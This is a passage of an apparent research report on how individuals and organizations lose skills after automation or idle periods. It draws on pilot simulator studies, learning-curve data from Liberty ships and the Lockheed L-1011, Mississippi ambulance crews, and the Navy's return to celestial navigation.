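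This doesn't show that adding steps makes a task easier to remember. In Tatel's data, the complex tasks tended to be real work, such as medical procedures, and the simple ones tended to be laboratory exercises. People may train harder for real work and care more about doing it well. How a task is organized probably matters too. Prophet's 1976 review of flying skills concluded that control tasks and procedures are retained about equally well once task organization is taken into account. People may therefore remember a long procedure in which each step suggests the next better than a short list of arbitrary settings.

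How well people first learn a task strongly affects how well they do it after a gap in practice. Prophet called it the most important influence, but found that the amount people forget depends mainly on the length of the gap. By this account, an expert and a novice lose similar amounts and the expert stays ahead. Some experiments found a larger advantage for people with more training. In a simulated space mission, people who had practised 60 times lost twice as much as people who had practised 120 times.

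The advantage of extra practice doesn't always last. Ammons and colleagues (1958) gave students either one or eight hours of practice at keeping a pointer on a moving target. Two years later, the groups performed equally well. Even eight hours is far less practice than a career provides, so the result gives little reason to think that a surgeon with twenty years of practice would lose the whole advantage in two years.

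Office work is largely missing from this research. Tatel excluded tasks without a significant physical component, which rules out most accounting, underwriting and legal analysis. Arthur and colleagues included mental tasks, but 111 of their 178 main effect sizes came from artificial ones. Anyone estimating how quickly a tax official forgets how to assess a return has to extrapolate from rather different activities.

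### Relearning takes less time than learning

People who have lost a skill usually regain it faster than they first acquired it, and the time they save is called relearning savings. In one of the earliest studies, the psychologist Swift learned to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, then retrained for 11 days. In another early study, Hill tested his own typing after 25 years without practice and again after 50, when he was over 80. Swift and Hill each tested only themselves, but Tatel reports that the early studies agreed that relearning was quicker.

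A 1972 review by Gardlin and Sitterley, which Gawron summarizes, found that people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half the original number of practice runs. Nearly half could still be a long time if the original training lasted years, but licensed pilots needed far less. In a 1971 study of instrument flying, commercial pilots' proficiency kept declining until about five and a half years after they qualified. They regained it with 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air. Private pilots needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours in the air. A private licence in the United States normally requires at least 40 hours of flying.

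Park and colleagues' model does not account for relearning savings. Its learning rate depends only on a person's present capability, so a lapsed expert and a complete beginner with the same score learn at the same speed. The model therefore probably overstates how long former practitioners need to recover their skills. For them, the claim that rebuilding skill takes longer than the situation allows is weak if the organization has a few days, an instructor and the necessary equipment, but much stronger if they have to take over within minutes.

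### Keeping a skill fresh or letting it lapse

An organization can give its staff regular practice, or let the skill lapse and retrain them when it needs the skill again. Even occasional practice appears to help. Tatel found that people lost accuracy more slowly when they had some chance to perform the task between training and the final test. Sometimes that chance was only an earlier retention test. A regular unaided test might therefore both detect lost skill and slow the loss.

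The timing of practice also matters. In a 1965 study, practising weekly for six weeks worked better than a warm-up after two weeks. Researchers in the 1970s followed soldiers for 17 weeks after a refresher course and found that it had improved their performance on only some tasks.

The practice does not always have to be realistic. Grimsley (1969) trained 60 soldiers in three groups to operate a missile launch station. One group used a working panel, another used a panel without power, and the third used a reproduction. All three lost about the same amount of skill and needed about the same amount of retraining. In a later experiment on landing a spacecraft, people who rehearsed with a static display showed no significant loss of skill after four months. These results support Bainbridge's view that a simple simulator is enough for the basics.

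Letting a skill lapse can be the better choice if the organization will know in advance when it needs the skill. Wright (1973) surveyed US Army aviators whose current jobs did not involve flying. The results suggested that excusing them from flying and retraining them later would produce better pilots at lower cost than the traditional programme, which kept them in practice. An organization may not get enough warning to retrain people if its automation fails suddenly.

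No single refresher interval suits every task. If people lose half their gains in accuracy in about six and a half months, an annual course leaves them well below the standard they reached in training for much of the year. That may be acceptable for completing a form but not for resuscitation. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a first aid and life support assessment two years after they qualified. A pass rate can exaggerate the average loss, as in Park and colleagues' calibration, but a hospital can't rely on students who fail.

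### Airline pilots without their automation

Compared with most laboratory volunteers, airline pilots are more like employees whose work a machine has taken over. An autopilot steers for much of the flight and a flight management computer handles navigation, but pilots must be able to do both themselves. Their skills can therefore erode even while they continue to fly.

The usual starting point for this research is a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls if they had learned these skills well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position.

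Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, see the same distinction in US rules on recent experience. Pilots may still fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but they lose the right to fly by instruments after six months.

Casner and colleagues then tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, including 623 in the previous year. The researchers varied which automatic systems the pilots could use during the arrival at an airport, the approach to the runway, and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. An experienced co-pilot carried out any task the pilot delegated but gave no advice.

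The table gives the errors the pilots made when they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to move the controls. It then gives the errors they made when they navigated by radio beacons without the flight management computer.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Flying by hand: more than 10 knots off the assigned speed on arrival | 7 of 48 |
| Flying by hand: more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude on arrival | 5 of 48 |
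| Flying by hand: speed errors on the approach | 3 of 48 |
| Flying by hand: altitude errors on the approach | 0 of 48 |
| Flying by hand: speed errors in the missed approach | 12 of 32 |
| Navigating: more than 300 feet off an assigned altitude | 5 of 32 |
| Navigating: wrong final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Navigating: missed approach point in the wrong place | 7 of 16 |
| Navigating: descent below the permitted minimum | 3 of 16 |
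| Navigating: wrong heading after the missed approach | 6 of 16 |

With the autopilot on, the same pilots made four speed errors and one altitude error in 48 attempts each on arrival. They did somewhat worse flying by hand, but the difference on arrival was not statistically significant. Speed control in the missed approach is the main exception. The article's results table attributes the 12 errors to flying without the flight director and two to flying with it, but its text says the reverse.

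Navigation caused more serious trouble, and only one pilot completed the route without a navigation error. Almost all could tune the beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. Their mistakes came later, when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and prepare for the next step. All 16 said they had once had considerable training in this kind of navigation, but none practised it even occasionally.

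The researchers also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument faults, then introduced three faults. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 pilots slowed the aircraft until it triggered a stall warning. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar faults, so their pilots do not learn a general way to diagnose others.

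Pilots whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). This fits the idea that following the computer's work helps preserve navigation skills. But 16 pilots are too few to confirm it, and the inattentive pilots might always have been weaker navigators.

The study measured how well the pilots could work without automation. It did not measure how much skill they had lost, because they had not taken the same test years earlier and there was no comparison group that still navigated by beacon every day. Some of the faults might also have confused newly trained pilots. The results are good evidence that these pilots would have struggled to take back navigation immediately, but weaker evidence that automation caused all of the difficulty.

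### Pilots with more and less recent practice

In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), working in Germany, compared pilots with different amounts of recent practice. They asked 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers to land by hand after the autopilot failed. The researchers measured how far each pilot strayed from the localizer, a radio beam that marks the centre line of the runway, and the glide slope, a second beam that marks the correct angle of descent. Cockpit displays show the deviation in dots, and licensing standards allow no more than one.

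Seven of the captains exceeded the limit, compared with two of the first officers. The captains' error on a combined measure was 2.5 times the first officers' on the localizer (0.025 against 0.010) and 2.3 times on the glide slope (0.035 against 0.015). The captains had more than four times as many total flight hours but had averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers.

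The captains were also 20 years older on average and had left flight school much earlier, so this comparison can't isolate practice. *Flying the Needles*, by Haslbeck and Hoermann, goes further by including captains and first officers from both kinds of route. *Flying the Needles* (2016) covers 126 randomly selected pilots. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give the groups' average experience:

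| Group | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school | Total flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 16.1 | 5.8 | 3,438 |
| Short-haul captains | 16.6 | 18.1 | 11,276 |
| Long-haul first officers | 2.4 | 12.2 | 7,204 |
| Long-haul captains | 3.5 | 24.4 | 14,969 |

The strongest predictor of accuracy was whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul, and the long-haul pilots flew less accurately. If time since flight school were the main cause, long-haul first officers should have had an advantage over short-haul captains. Aircraft type remains a confounding factor, because the long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, which weighs more than four times as much as the short-haul A320, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Testing some pilots before and after they moved between the fleets would give a clearer answer.

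In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 pilots on one type of aircraft, the Boeing 737-300. They had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand in the previous month. Pilots who had flown more of these approaches tended to keep a steadier airspeed in the test (r = −0.44, after allowing for total flying hours). Total hours had no significant relationship with any measure of performance. Long-term experience of flying by hand was associated with smoother use of the controls in some phases, but not with keeping closer to the intended path or speed.

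A correlation of this size means that recent practice accounts for about a fifth of the differences in airspeed control. Ebbatson compared practice with more than 70 measures of performance, so a few correlations would probably have looked significant by chance. Twelve did, more than chance would normally produce, and the one with airspeed control was the strongest. However, pilots partly choose when to switch off the automation, and those who are good at flying by hand may do it more often because they enjoy it or feel safe doing it.

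Total flight time can still matter, despite Ebbatson's finding. In a 1973 study of private and commercial pilots described by Gawron, those with more total flight time performed better. The difference between 100 hours and 1,000 may matter much more than the difference between 5,000 and 15,000. Past a certain point, an airline would probably learn more about a pilot's current handling from the number of manual approaches flown last month than from total hours.

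### Why the cockpit studies differ

Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skills survive reasonably well, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that they erode. Much of the disagreement comes from their different standards. Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter operationally, such as a needle moving to the edge of its scale, while Haslbeck and Hoermann continuously measured smaller deviations. A pilot can become less precise without making an error that Casner and colleagues would have counted, and they did notice some "rustiness".

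Casner and colleagues compared the same pilots with and without automation, while the German researchers compared pilots who practised often with pilots who didn't. Casner's 16 American pilots were volunteers, and less confident pilots may have stayed away, whereas the airline in the German studies selected its pilots at random. The pilots in the German studies also flew in cloud and gusty wind, which would expose weaknesses that an easier approach might hide.

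Haslbeck and colleagues did not test navigation without a computer, so their results don't contradict Casner and colleagues' clearest finding. Hand skills and mental skills also overlap. Expert pilots told Ebbatson that they fly by predicting what the aircraft will do next, so they need fewer corrections. A pilot who predicts badly has to correct more often, which leaves less attention for everything else.

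Together, the studies suggest that a pilot taking over can usually keep the aircraft under control, though less precisely than someone in regular practice. The greater danger is losing track of the situation. An employer who checks only whether staff can still operate the controls may therefore miss a decline in their ability to follow what is happening.

### Accidents, rules and grounded pilots

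Poor manual flying can contribute to real accidents. Ebbatson describes one, investigated in Britain, in which the pilots of an Airbus A321 chose to land by hand in fairly mild weather. They hadn't selected the right mode, so the flight director didn't prompt them to descend and the aircraft ended up slightly too high. This was recoverable, but the pilot flying couldn't stabilize the approach and let the speed fall too far. The aircraft landed heavily and its tail struck the runway. The investigators found no fault with the aircraft and named the pilot's inadequate manual flying as a significant factor.

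This accident shows that weak manual flying can damage a working airliner, but not that automation weakened the pilot's skill. Nobody had measured that skill before and after years of automated flying, and the pilot may never have been especially good. One accident also cannot show how common the problem is.

The same caution applies to Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. Haslbeck and colleagues cite it as an example of inadequate manual skill caused by a lack of recent practice and training. But unreliable airspeed also led to a stall warning for 15 of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues tested in a simulator, so the difficulty of the situation may explain part of what looks like lost skill.

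Regulators have mostly responded by encouraging practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert urging airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. This is a serious gap if recent practice matters as much as Ebbatson's results suggest.

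APS, a company that sells pilot training, cites a survey by the airline association IATA in which 91.9% of pilots wanted training to put more emphasis on unexpected changes between automatic and manual flight. The survey did not measure how much skill pilots had lost.

The COVID-19 pandemic then took many pilots out of the cockpit. According to Fortune (2021), Rajee Olaganathan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University examined a US database of safety reports and found one report connected with a lack of proficiency in the eight months before March 2020 and ten in the next eight months, all involving landings. The rise may reflect lost skill, but the numbers are small, and pilots who expect to be rusty may be more likely to report a bad landing.

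In 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published *Practical scenario SKILL DECAY Flight and Cabin Crew*, guidance for crews returning after more than six to twelve months away. The agency lists nine competences, including manual flying, decision making and teamwork, and warns that they decay by different amounts. An airline that followed this reasoning would test each competence separately, since a pilot who lands well may still be slow to diagnose a fault.

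Pilots' own accounts are consistent with this. *The role of self study in addressing competency decline among airline pilots* reports a survey of 234 pilots grounded by the pandemic. They expected manual flying to suffer most, but they recovered it quickly once they returned to work, while other parts of the job took significantly longer. According to *CAT Leader Forum Skills Decay*, a workshop report from the aviation training publisher Halldale, very experienced pilots who have been away for weeks or a few months recover basic handling in less than one full simulator session.

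Both reports rely largely on the judgment of pilots or instructors, and pilots, at least, can misjudge their own ability. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which pilots rated themselves more highly than their simulator performance justified and flew below certification standards. An organization that plans to take back a function should therefore test its staff on it rather than rely on their own assessment of whether they can still perform it.

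### From individual pilots to whole organizations

The airline pilots in these experiments had many advantages in retaining their skills. They had all been proficient once, they still worked as pilots, and they returned to the simulator for regular checks. The pilots studied by Haslbeck and colleagues had four simulator sessions a year. Those studied by Casner and colleagues had spent about a quarter of their flying hours in aircraft without a flight management computer. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future pilots receive less training in basic flying.

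Only a person who once had a skill can save time by relearning it. If that person leaves, a replacement who has never done the work has to complete the whole training. The hour and a half that commercial pilots needed to regain proficiency therefore doesn't show how long an airline would need to reach proficiency if it employed only people who had never flown by instruments.

Those pilots also had an instructor, a working aircraft and an agreed standard to meet. An organization without these has to obtain them first, so it should plan for at least the time an individual needs to relearn, even if its former practitioners are available.

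## Production records and the rate of organizational forgetting

Manufacturers' records can show what an organization loses when people leave, if they include the hours of labour that went into each aircraft or ship. Experiments on individuals can't show this because they test the same people before and after a gap in practice. When the hours per unit rise again after a slack period, the company may have lost some of the skill it had built up. Economists have used such records to estimate the monthly retention rate, δ, the share of accumulated production experience that survives from one month to the next.

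### The learning curve, with and without forgetting

In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft took less and less labour as a factory built more of them. The usual formula for this learning curve is

L = A × E^(−b)

The labour needed to build a unit is L = A × E^(−b), where A is the labour needed for the first unit, E is the number of units built so far, including this one, and b determines how quickly the labour falls. Doubling E multiplies the labour by 2^(−b). Wright's estimates suggested a fall of about 20% per doubling, so b is about 0.32. At that rate, if the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000 and the fourth takes 64,000.

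In this formula, an aircraft built fifteen years ago adds as much to the company's skill as one built last month. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, dropped that assumption and let old experience fade:

E(this month) = δ × E(last month) + output(last month)

If δ is 1, nothing fades and the ordinary learning curve returns. If δ is 0.9, the company loses a tenth of its experience every month and has to keep producing just to stay where it is. At a steady rate of output, experience stops growing once the monthly loss equals the monthly output, which happens at E = output / (1 − δ). For δ = 0.96, that is 25 months' worth of output, however long the company has been in business. (This δ is unrelated to the one in Park and colleagues' model, which stood for social pressure.)

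Researchers can't observe experience, E, directly, so they choose a value of δ, use the output records to calculate what E would have been each month, and check how well it predicts the labour that went into each unit. They keep the combination of δ and b that predicts best. This works only if output has risen and fallen. Benkard (2000) points out in *Learning and Forgetting* that when output is steady, learning of 20% per doubling without forgetting can look the same as learning of 25% with 5% forgetting.

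### Wartime shipyards

Argote and colleagues studied US shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standardized cargo vessels of the Second World War. They concluded that knowledge gained through production fades rapidly, and that a yard's total past output greatly overstates how much of that knowledge it still has. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an online essay, quotes the complexity researcher César Hidalgo, who summarizes their estimate as a loss of 15 to 25% a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building ships would have 3 to 14% of its knowledge left after a year.

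Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, studied the same ships again using primary records from the US National Archives. The new estimates of forgetting were much smaller and, in Thompson's words, "may well be zero". The records allowed Thompson to account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to a more difficult vessel will need more hours per ship even if its workers have forgotten nothing.

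An earlier article, Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), found that estimates of learning changed when they accounted for the yards' investment in equipment, and that some of the gain in productivity came at the expense of the ships' quality. If new cranes or hastier welding explain part of the fall in labor hours, attributing the whole fall to experience gives the wrong estimate of how much skill there was to lose.

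Later writers report Thompson's forgetting estimates differently. Hidalgo's summary gives a loss of 3 to 6% a month, which would leave 48 to 69% of a yard's experience after a year. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, cite the same article for a figure of 35%. The two sources may have picked different estimates, since Thompson tried several forms of the learning curve. All these figures imply much slower loss than the 1990 study found, so that study is a poor basis for predicting how much an organization would forget today.

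### The Lockheed L-1011

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984 and gave Benkard its records of the direct labour on each one. The records for 238 aircraft were complete enough to use. Airlines' orders were erratic, so output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. This variation makes the L-1011 a better test of forgetting than a military programme with a smooth schedule.

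Lockheed's first 112 L-1011s followed an ordinary learning curve, and labour per aircraft fell by about 30% with each doubling of cumulative output. Labour reached its low at aircraft 112, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. The hours then rose even as Lockheed built more aircraft, and reached another peak at aircraft 181, completed in March 1980.

An ordinary learning curve for the whole production run left about 45% of the variation in log labour unexplained. Accounting for the line's speed reduced this to about a third. When Benkard also let experience fade, the unexplained share fell to 9%, with a retention rate (δ) of 0.952.

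In 1978 Lockheed began building a shorter version, the L-1011-500, alongside the others. Benkard estimated that about 70% of the experience of building one version carried over to the other, so the first of the new aircraft needed about 25% more labour than an older version would have. Accounting for this raises δ to 0.960, because some of the extra labour that would otherwise look like forgetting was due to the new version.

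Firms also tend to get more orders when production is going well and they can charge less, so high output could look like the cause of low labour requirements when it is partly the result. To reduce this problem, Benkard relied on changes in output that were predictable from outside factors, such as oil prices and the state of the world economy.

The main rival explanation is that building two versions at once was inefficient. A formula with no forgetting and a fixed penalty for the years of joint production leaves only 7% of the variation unexplained, as little as Benkard's preferred version does. Benkard rejected it because it misses the early rise in labour and the later peak, and can't explain why the L-1011-500 took more and more labour for about two years after its introduction, while output was rising. The case for forgetting therefore rests on the timing of changes in labour over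 a few years at one company.

Benkard also considered whether Lockheed had kept idle workers on its payroll during the slump. If it had, the hours per aircraft should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked after output had recovered.

Lockheed probably lost skill because its workers kept leaving or changing jobs. It laid workers off when orders fell and often couldn't get the same ones back. Its union contract also gave senior employees the right to "bump" junior ones out of their jobs in a layoff, and to move up when a better job became vacant. A single vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn, even if they remembered everything about their old ones.

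### What a year without production would cost

With δ = 0.96, a factory that builds nothing keeps 0.96¹², or 61%, of its experience after a year. It has half left after 17 months and less than 9% after five years.

The learning rate converts this into extra labour. Benkard's estimates, once they allow for forgetting, run from 35 to 40% per doubling. They are higher than the 30% for the first 112 aircraft because forgetting had hidden some of the learning. They correspond to values of b from 0.62 to 0.74, so the labour per aircraft after an idle year is

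(1 / 0.61)^b = 1.36 to 1.43 times the previous level

or an increase of 36 to 43%. After five idle years, an aircraft would take 4.6 to 6.1 times as much labour as before. Lockheed's first L-1011 took about six times as much as its best one, so five years would put the company roughly back where it started.

The equation also gives a time for recovery. If the factory resumes its old rate of output, the gap between its experience and the old level halves every 17 months, the same rate at which experience fades when the factory is idle. A year after the end of a one-year stoppage, each aircraft would still take around 20% more labour than before. With enough orders to double its output, the company would regain its old experience in about eight months. Recovery in this model depends on how much work the factory has, and a company with the same number of staff would build fewer aircraft at first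 because each takes longer.

These recovery times are extrapolations. The equation does not distinguish returning employees from beginners, so, like Park and colleagues' model, it does not account for people relearning a skill faster than they first learned it. It probably overstates recovery time if most of the former staff come back.

### Strikes and missing parts

*Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* (Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, 2012) argues that studies such as Benkard's exaggerate forgetting because they leave out ordinary disruptions. Nickelsburg and Pilarski knew what tended to hold up the MD-80 airliner's assembly line because they had analysed its production costs as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes how they tested the idea.

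The analysis began with strikes on the MD-80 and L-1011 lines. Assembly workers stopped practising during a strike, but supervisors and managers took their places and kept the knowledge of production in use. Costs rose slightly just before and after the strikes, then quickly returned to normal. Forgetting can't explain the rise before the strikes, because nobody had yet stopped work.

How much this counts against Benkard depends on the length of the gap. The Lockheed strike lasted three months. At δ = 0.96, even three months without any production would leave 88% of a company's experience and raise labour by only 8 to 9%, so a slight increase is about what Benkard's estimate predicts. A loss of 25% a month, the upper figure for the shipyards, would raise labour by 70 to 90% at the same learning rates. The strikes are therefore strong evidence against very fast forgetting. The quick return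 to normal fits Benkard's equation less well, because the equation predicts a slow return, although a few per cent of extra labour might be hard to detect among the other things that affect an aircraft's cost.

A strike also differs from a layoff because the workers return to their own jobs with most of their skill intact, and their managers have been doing the work in the meantime. An employer that dismisses its staff after automating a task has none of these advantages unless it arranges them.

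Kleiner and colleagues then built a model of MD-80 costs that included strikes, parts shortages and the number of aircraft that airlines had grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline that urgently needs a part may ask the manufacturer to take it from an unfinished aircraft. The model closely matched actual costs, including a rise as the company increased output to meet new orders. According to Clement, that rise could therefore be explained without organizational forgetting.

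They applied the same model to the L-1011 and again found a much smaller role for forgetting. This test is weaker because they had no Lockheed data on parts shortages and used a substitute measure. Benkard had tried adding the 1977 strike to the calculation, but it explained almost nothing. The strike came when Lockheed was building very few aircraft, more than two years before the second peak in labour.

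Parts shortages are harder to rule out. They are most likely when a manufacturer speeds up after a slump, which is also when it has the most new and reassigned workers. Either explanation could therefore account for rising labour requirements at such times, including the two years when L-1011-500 production became less efficient while output grew. Without Lockheed's own records of missing parts, it's difficult to tell how much each contributed to the increase, so Benkard's 0.96 is best treated as a low estimate of how much experience Lockheed retained.

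For an organization that wants to take back a function, the dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for estimating the delay. Former experts can't build an aircraft without parts, and a supplier may need months to restart production. A company that wrongly blames forgetting might pay for retraining when it needs to order parts.

### Who leaves and who stays

A falling δ can mean that employees have lost skill from lack of practice or that they have left. Factory records seldom show which, because hundreds of people work on each aircraft. David and Brachet were able to separate the two effects for ambulance crews in Mississippi. They reconstructed each paramedic's work history from about 613,000 ambulance runs for injured patients between 1991 and 2005, and analysed performance from 2001 onwards.

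The researchers measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at the hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers send whichever ambulance is close and available, so experienced paramedics don't systematically get easier patients. As a check, the researchers tested whether paramedics' experience affected how long dispatchers took to alert them, which paramedics can't influence, and found no effect.

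David and Brachet found that an ambulance company keeps about 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next, equivalent to a monthly retention rate (δ) of about 0.89. At that rate, 24% remains after a year.

They then let the experience of current and former employees fade at different rates in their model. The company kept 77% of the value of a current paramedic's experience over a quarter, but only 37% if the paramedic had left. Skill decay therefore reduced the value by 23 percentage points, and departure reduced it by another 40. After adjusting for what new recruits contribute, they attributed 62% of organizational forgetting to turnover and 38% to individual skill decay.

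This ratio comes from the version of the analysis that controls for the most differences between runs. Turnover also has a larger effect than skill decay in the other versions that follow each ambulance district over time, though only slightly in one of them. Skill decay has the larger effect in the versions that compare districts with one another, but these are less reliable because ambulance runs take longer in rural areas however experienced the crew is.

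Paramedics who stayed lost experience at a rate similar to what psychologists have measured in individuals. They retained 77% of their experience each quarter, which gives a half-life of about eight months. Tatel and Ackerman found half-lives of 6.5 to 13 months for recently trained skills.

Earlier studies tried to account for turnover by including companies' hiring and departure rates. David and Brachet found that these rates captured little of the effect, because two companies can have the same turnover while one loses a veteran and the other a recruit. Studies that relied on these rates may therefore have underestimated how much skill companies lose when people leave.

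### Automation with and without layoffs

The ambulance estimates allow a rough comparison between two employers that automate the same task, one that keeps all its former practitioners in other work and one that dismisses them. If the quarterly rates held for a full year, the first would keep about 35% of its experience (0.77⁴) and the second about 2% (0.37⁴).

The second figure may even be too high, because the paramedics who left in Mississippi had colleagues who stayed and could have learned from them. When a whole department leaves at once, no such colleagues remain. On the other hand, David and Brachet assumed that nobody who left came back. An employer that can rehire former staff recovers whatever skill they still have, so a list of people willing to return could be valuable in the first year or two. Benkard likewise suggests that companies plan for rehiring the people they lay off.

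Whom an employer dismisses also matters. An employer that cuts a department by half might keep most of its experience by retaining the veterans, or lose most of it by offering them early retirement, even though the reduction in headcount would be the same.

Keeping employees preserves less of their skill if they move to different work. Paramedics who attended more medical emergencies, such as strokes and cardiac arrests, did not become measurably faster with injured patients. Lockheed's workers carried over about 70% of their experience between two versions of one airliner, but the two shared a production line and most tasks. An insurer that moves its claims assessors into sales should probably expect a result closer to the paramedics' than to Lockheed's.

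### How far the estimates disagree

The table converts each estimate to a monthly rate and shows what it implies for an organization that stops producing. The figures for the pizza franchises come from David and Brachet's account of a 1995 study by Darr, Argote and Epple.

| Setting and source | Monthly retention, δ | Experience left after a year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships: 1990 study, in Hidalgo's summary | 0.75 to 0.85 | 3 to 14% | 2 to 4 months |
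| Liberty ships: 2007 study, in David and Brachet's account | 0.92 | 35% | 8 months |
| Liberty ships: 2007 study, in Hidalgo's summary | 0.94 to 0.97 | 48 to 69% | 11 to 23 months |
| Liberty ships: 2007 study, if forgetting is zero | 1 | 100% | never |
| L-1011 airliners: Benkard | 0.952 to 0.960 | 55 to 61% | 14 to 17 months |
| Mississippi ambulances: David and Brachet | 0.89 | 24% | 6 months |
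| Pizza franchises: Darr and colleagues | 0.78 | 5% | 3 months |

For the Liberty ships alone, estimates of forgetting range from almost total loss within a year to no loss at all. An organization can't use a rate from this table to plan its own recovery.

Some of the variation between industries may be real. Pizza franchises and ambulance services lose staff quickly and rely heavily on what individual workers have learned. Benkard noted that the industries where researchers had found forgetting were all labour-intensive and had fairly high turnover. A company whose process depends mainly on machines might retain more knowledge, if it keeps the machines.

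A low retention rate can also lead to only a small fall in performance. David and Brachet's estimates for individual paramedics imply that losing three quarters of their experience would lengthen an average run by about 5%, or nearly two minutes. Driving takes up much of an ambulance run, and there is a limit to how much experience can shorten a drive. The same loss of experience at Lockheed would more than double the labour per aircraft.

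Two minutes may be too low for someone who stops altogether. In a separate calculation, each additional day since a paramedic's last run with an injured patient added about a second, which would come to six minutes over a year. But the average paramedic had such a run every five days, so the data provide little evidence about absences that long.

### From slow production to an automated task

None of these organizations handed its work to a machine. Lockheed built at least four L-1011s even in its slowest year, and ambulance companies never stopped answering calls. The figures for an idle year are therefore extrapolations beyond the data. Skill could be lost faster after a complete stop, because the company may sell its tools or lose its last experienced supervisor. It could also be lost more slowly if the company expects to resume and tries to keep its people and records, since the equation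 leaves out any experience built through drills or manuals.

Automation often leaves people with a small share of the work. According to the equation, if a company permanently cuts the amount its workers produce to a fifth, its experience eventually falls to a fifth as well. At Benkard's learning rates, each unit then takes about three times as much labour. This estimate is too pessimistic if the company gives all the remaining work to a small team, because each member can practise as often as before and the team may stay fully competent. The team will still be too small to take back the whole function, but it can train others.

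Lockheed also changed its production methods very little, so old experience remained relevant. A task that software has handled for five years may have new rules, new customers and a different data format, which returning staff would have to learn while also relearning what they had forgotten.

Forgetting can make it expensive to take work back without making it impossible. Lockheed built its first L-1011 with about six times the labour of its most efficient one, so even a company that had lost nearly all its experience of that aircraft could presumably build another, given enough money and time. The owner of such a function can decide whether taking it back is worth the price.

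An increase in the labour a task requires can make it impossible to finish on time if no additional staff are available. A payroll department that needs three days to pay everyone by hand, and has four, will pay some people late if the work takes 36% longer. A grid operator with ten minutes to decide where to cut the power will decide too late if a decision that used to take eight minutes now takes eleven. An organization can find out how close it is to this point by comparing the time its staff last needed for the task with the time they would have in an emergency.

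## Skills and products that organizations tried to revive

Unlike Lockheed and the Mississippi ambulance companies, some organizations drop a task almost completely and want it back years later, as three government cases show. The US Navy stopped teaching its sailors to navigate by the stars, then resumed. The US nuclear weapons programme had to relearn how to make a secret material called Fogbank. Britain began work on a new class of nuclear-powered submarine, the Astute, almost twenty years after designing the previous one. Only the Navy had automated its task. The other two stopped because the Cold War had ended and they had less to build.

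### Finding a ship by the stars

A navigator uses a sextant, a hand-held instrument, to measure the angle between a star and the horizon. An almanac gives the point on the Earth's surface directly below the star at that moment. If the star is 50 degrees above the horizon, the ship is 40 degrees of arc from that point. Each degree is 60 nautical miles, so the distance is 2,400 nautical miles. The ship could be anywhere on a circle of that radius around the point, but the navigator already knows roughly where the ship is and needs to draw only a short piece of the circle, which looks like a straight line on the chart. Lines from three stars make a small triangle, and the ship is probably inside it.

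*Written in the Stars* (Lowe, 2020) describes sailors on the aircraft carrier Eisenhower taking these sights about an hour before sunrise and an hour after sunset, when they can see both the stars and the horizon. An error of a sixtieth of a degree moves the line of position by one nautical mile, and near the equator a clock that is four seconds wrong can move it as far.

Navigating by the stars is much less precise than the Global Positioning System (GPS), which is accurate to within yards. An instructor at the US Naval Academy told the Associated Press that a skilled navigator may get within 1.5 miles of the ship's true position. Another instructor, in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*, put the error at up to several miles. Beginners do much worse. One of the Eisenhower's sailors was 40 nautical miles out on her first attempt and could later get within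 10. A position that rough is good enough in the middle of an ocean but useless near a reef, so the stars can replace GPS for only part of a voyage.

### When the Navy stopped, and when it started again

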